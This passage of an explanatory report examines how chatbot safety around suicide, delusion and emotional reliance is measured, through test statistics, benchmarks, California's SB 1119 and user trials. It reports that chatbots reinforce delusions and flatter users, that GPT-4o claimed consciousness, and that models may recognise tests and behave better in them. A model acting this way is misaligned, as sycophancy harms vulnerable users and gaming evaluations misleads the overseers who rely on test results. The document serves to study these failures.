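| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

For severe symptoms, the automated test's failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Live traffic showed a reduction of 65%, and clinicians found a reduction of 39%. These figures differ partly because they measure different things, so all three could be correct.

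The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measurements compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians also disagreed with one another, which alone can make an improvement look smaller. For example, if undesired replies fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, but each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, within the 71% to 77% range that OpenAI reported. This is only an illustration, since some of the real disagreement must have been about what a good reply is rather than random error.

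An automated grader applies its grading guides more consistently than human reviewers do and can read far more conversations. But OpenAI used the same guides in training, so the grader may keep passing any kind of harmful reply that the guides don't cover.

The difficult test sets create another distortion because OpenAI built them around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of 10,000 prompts. If a researcher runs the same model again on the 1,000 failures, it will pass about 900 of them, an apparent improvement from 0% to 90% even though the model hasn't changed.

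OpenAI ran the finished tests on both the August version and the new one, so chance probably explains little of the new version's gain. The tests could still exaggerate the progress, because they focus on the old model's weaknesses and may miss new ones. Developers should also keep testing other abilities. In the same set of results, the new version's rate of false answers to short factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

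Live traffic shows how people use the product, but the results leave out any delusional spiral that OpenAI's detectors miss. OpenAI also published only the relative change. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% of replies, or from 1% to 0.35%, and outsiders need the actual rates to know how many people still receive a bad reply.

An outside assessment provides some support. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a laboratory at Stanford Medicine reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had recently improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. OpenAI's update may therefore have helped most in conversations where the danger was obvious.

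### From a failure rate to a number of people

Even a very good score can leave many people without help. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, that would be 1.5 million people a week. The table assumes that each of them has one conversation in which ChatGPT should give a referral.

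| Share of referrals that ChatGPT misses | People who get no referral in a week |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 15,000 |
| 5% | 75,000 |

A chatbot that exactly met the institute's 95% standard would fail to refer 75,000 people a week. The institute's 26% failure rate came from selected prompts on teenagers' accounts, so it shouldn't be applied to all of these users. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, since many people would appear in more than one week. Missed referrals also can't be counted as deaths, because many of these people will have other support and some would ignore a referral.

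A fault that causes harm in one conversation in 100,000 will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 conversations, but it could affect 10,000 people if a billion users had one conversation each. Developers therefore need to monitor the product after release, however good the test results were.

### Benchmarks for sycophancy and delusion

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases that researchers can run on many models. Outsiders can use it to compare different companies' models, which they can't do with OpenAI's internal tests. Early benchmarks for delusion relied on invented conversations. Sam Paech created *Spiral-Bench*, which used simulated users, and found that every model tested reinforced delusions to some degree.

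Researchers published several more tests in 2026, and each deals with a different weakness:

- *SPINE* (2026) measures whether a model becomes sycophantic when a user keeps up the pressure over many turns.
- *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses matched conversations to separate the effect of a user's delusion from the effect of their distress. A model might offer help to someone who is frightened but go along with someone who is calmly describing the same belief.
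- *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) follows beliefs that worsen over time, including in the early phase before acute psychosis, when treatment may still prevent it.
- *DelusionEval* (2026) measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, and criticises earlier benchmarks because none used data from real users.

Long tests matter because small risks accumulate. If a model has a 5% chance of giving in each time a user insists on a false belief, it will give in at least once in 40% of conversations with ten such attempts:

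1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

A test with one attempt would give the same model a score of 95%. The chance of failure may also rise as a real conversation continues, because the model's earlier concessions become part of the text it responds to.

The number of replies can also make a test seem larger than it is. *DelusionEval* describes an earlier study that produced 200 test items from a single simulated conversation. Those items can show how models respond to that user's story, but they are a poor guide to how models would treat another user with a different delusion.

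Judging the replies is hard for people too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Reviewers found that GPT-4o sometimes claimed to be conscious, and in one conversation it told the user to "stay with me". They generally thought GPT-5 was better at calming the user's delusional ideas, but one reviewer complained that it kept entertaining the ideas when it could have ended the discussion. Another first thought GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion, then decided on a second reading that it had repeated the same point in elaborate language.

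Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, even when they use the same scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on OpenAI's 2026 test of difficult conversations about self-harm, which measures compliance with the company's policies. The institute found some form of referral in 88% of ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm. These similar percentages don't show that the two tests nearly agree, because they measure different things. Researchers can make it harder for companies to train for a public benchmark by keeping some test conversations secret and replacing them regularly.

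### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people in the study and 50% for guessing. This shows that a model can often identify a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour.

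If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its score will be too high. For example, a model might fail in 10% of real conversations about delusions. If it recognises 40% of the conversations in a benchmark as tests and answers those perfectly, but still fails in 10% of the others, its measured failure rate will be 6%, two-fifths lower than the real rate.

Tests about mental health are often easy to recognise. An invented user may describe a textbook delusion in the first message, while a real person might spend days discussing physics before mentioning a discovery. The institute's testers discussed more than a dozen conditions from a single account, which no ordinary teenager would do. Testers can make their conversations more realistic by adapting real ones, with the users' consent, and spreading them over several days. They can also compare a model's replies in conversations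 it labels as tests with its replies in those it labels as real. Monitoring real conversations provides a further check.

### What California's SB 1119 will require

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves what to test and publish. California's SB 1119 will change this for companion chatbots that children may use. It became law as Adam's Law on 10 September 2026 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026).

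From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A modification counts if it materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. The assessment must:

- summarise the results of any tests for each harm the law covers, including physical harm and severe psychological harm
- describe how the company tested for these harms, and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted
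- explain why the company used no other tests, if it relied only on public benchmarks
- name any child safety organisations or experts that helped it develop new tests.

The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it has found, and document them. These rules require it to look for harm before release, but they set no pass mark or minimum number of tests. A company could lawfully report a 93% success rate from 100 conversations, although the true failure rate could be well above or below 7%.

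The first independent audit of a chatbot already on the market is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years. After the first audit, the company also needs one before making any substantial modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. For example, if OpenAI found in 2030 that a new model complied with its self-harm policies in 90% of replies instead of 97%, it would probably have to commission an audit before releasing the model. It might avoid this by arguing, as it did with GPT-5.6, that experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad replies.

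The auditor must report whether the company has policies for meeting the law's requirements and whether it follows them. The report must also describe the safeguards and the tests used to check that they work. The report is good evidence that the company carried out its measures, but weaker evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, because the law doesn't require the auditor to run new tests. An auditor could find that a company had properly documented a test that was too short or too easy.

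The law contains two versions of the audit rules. The second applies if AB 1405, a law creating a state registry for AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. The journalist Richard Ramos reports that the governor has signed AB 1405, so the second version will probably apply. It omits the first version's detailed rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. The strength of the audits will therefore depend partly on the standards AB 1405 sets for auditors.

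Outsiders will see only part of the results. The company must send a summary of each audit to the attorney general within 30 business days and publish a high-level summary within 90 days. The attorney general can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which will probably leave out many smaller companion apps. A better rule would make every company publish the numbers of test conversations, failures and false alarms for each harm, which would reveal few trade secrets.

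One provision requires companies to test their safety features with representative groups of children and parents by 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, to check that they can find and use the features. Such a test could have revealed that parents did not know about the delay before ChatGPT's alerts start. But a setting that parents can find may still not help their child.

### Effects on users themselves

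No study appears to have shown that a company's safeguard reduced delusions, hospital admissions or suicides. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave people different chatbots and measured the effects on users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss a real personal conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this is good evidence that reducing sycophancy can affect users as well as a chatbot's test scores. The study doesn't show an effect on mental illness, and the conversations were short.

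In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others, whichever version they used. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavier use may have led to loneliness, or loneliness to heavier use. The study shows that a long randomised trial is possible, though it tested conversation styles, not safeguards.

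Chat logs from real delusional spirals can help developers choose which changes to test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. This gives developers a reason to test whether limiting such messages shortens harmful conversations. It doesn't establish that limiting them would work, because people who were already becoming attached may have been more likely both to exchange such messages and to keep talking.

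Simulations can't settle the question either. In *Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?*, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 imitate Reddit users in long conversations with chatbots. *Lost in Delusion* notes that delusional language increased over these conversations. Like Chandra's simulated user, an imitation can't become ill, though it can show how a chatbot responds to a certain style of writing.

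Companies could run the missing trials during ordinary launches. OpenAI introduced the teen mode gradually, so some teenagers waited longer than others. If it had chosen the order at random, it could have compared teenagers who had the mode with those still waiting, without delaying the overall launch. With consent from teenagers and their parents, it could have surveyed both groups about sleep, loneliness and time spent with friends. Researchers would need to agree in advance to stop the comparison if one group was clearly worse off.

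Rare outcomes require much larger trials. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a chatbot-related psychiatric admission each year and a safeguard halves this rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 470,000 people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users, but its chat logs don't record who went to hospital. OpenAI would have to find nearly a million people willing to let independent researchers link their accounts to their medical records, and many of those at greatest risk might refuse.
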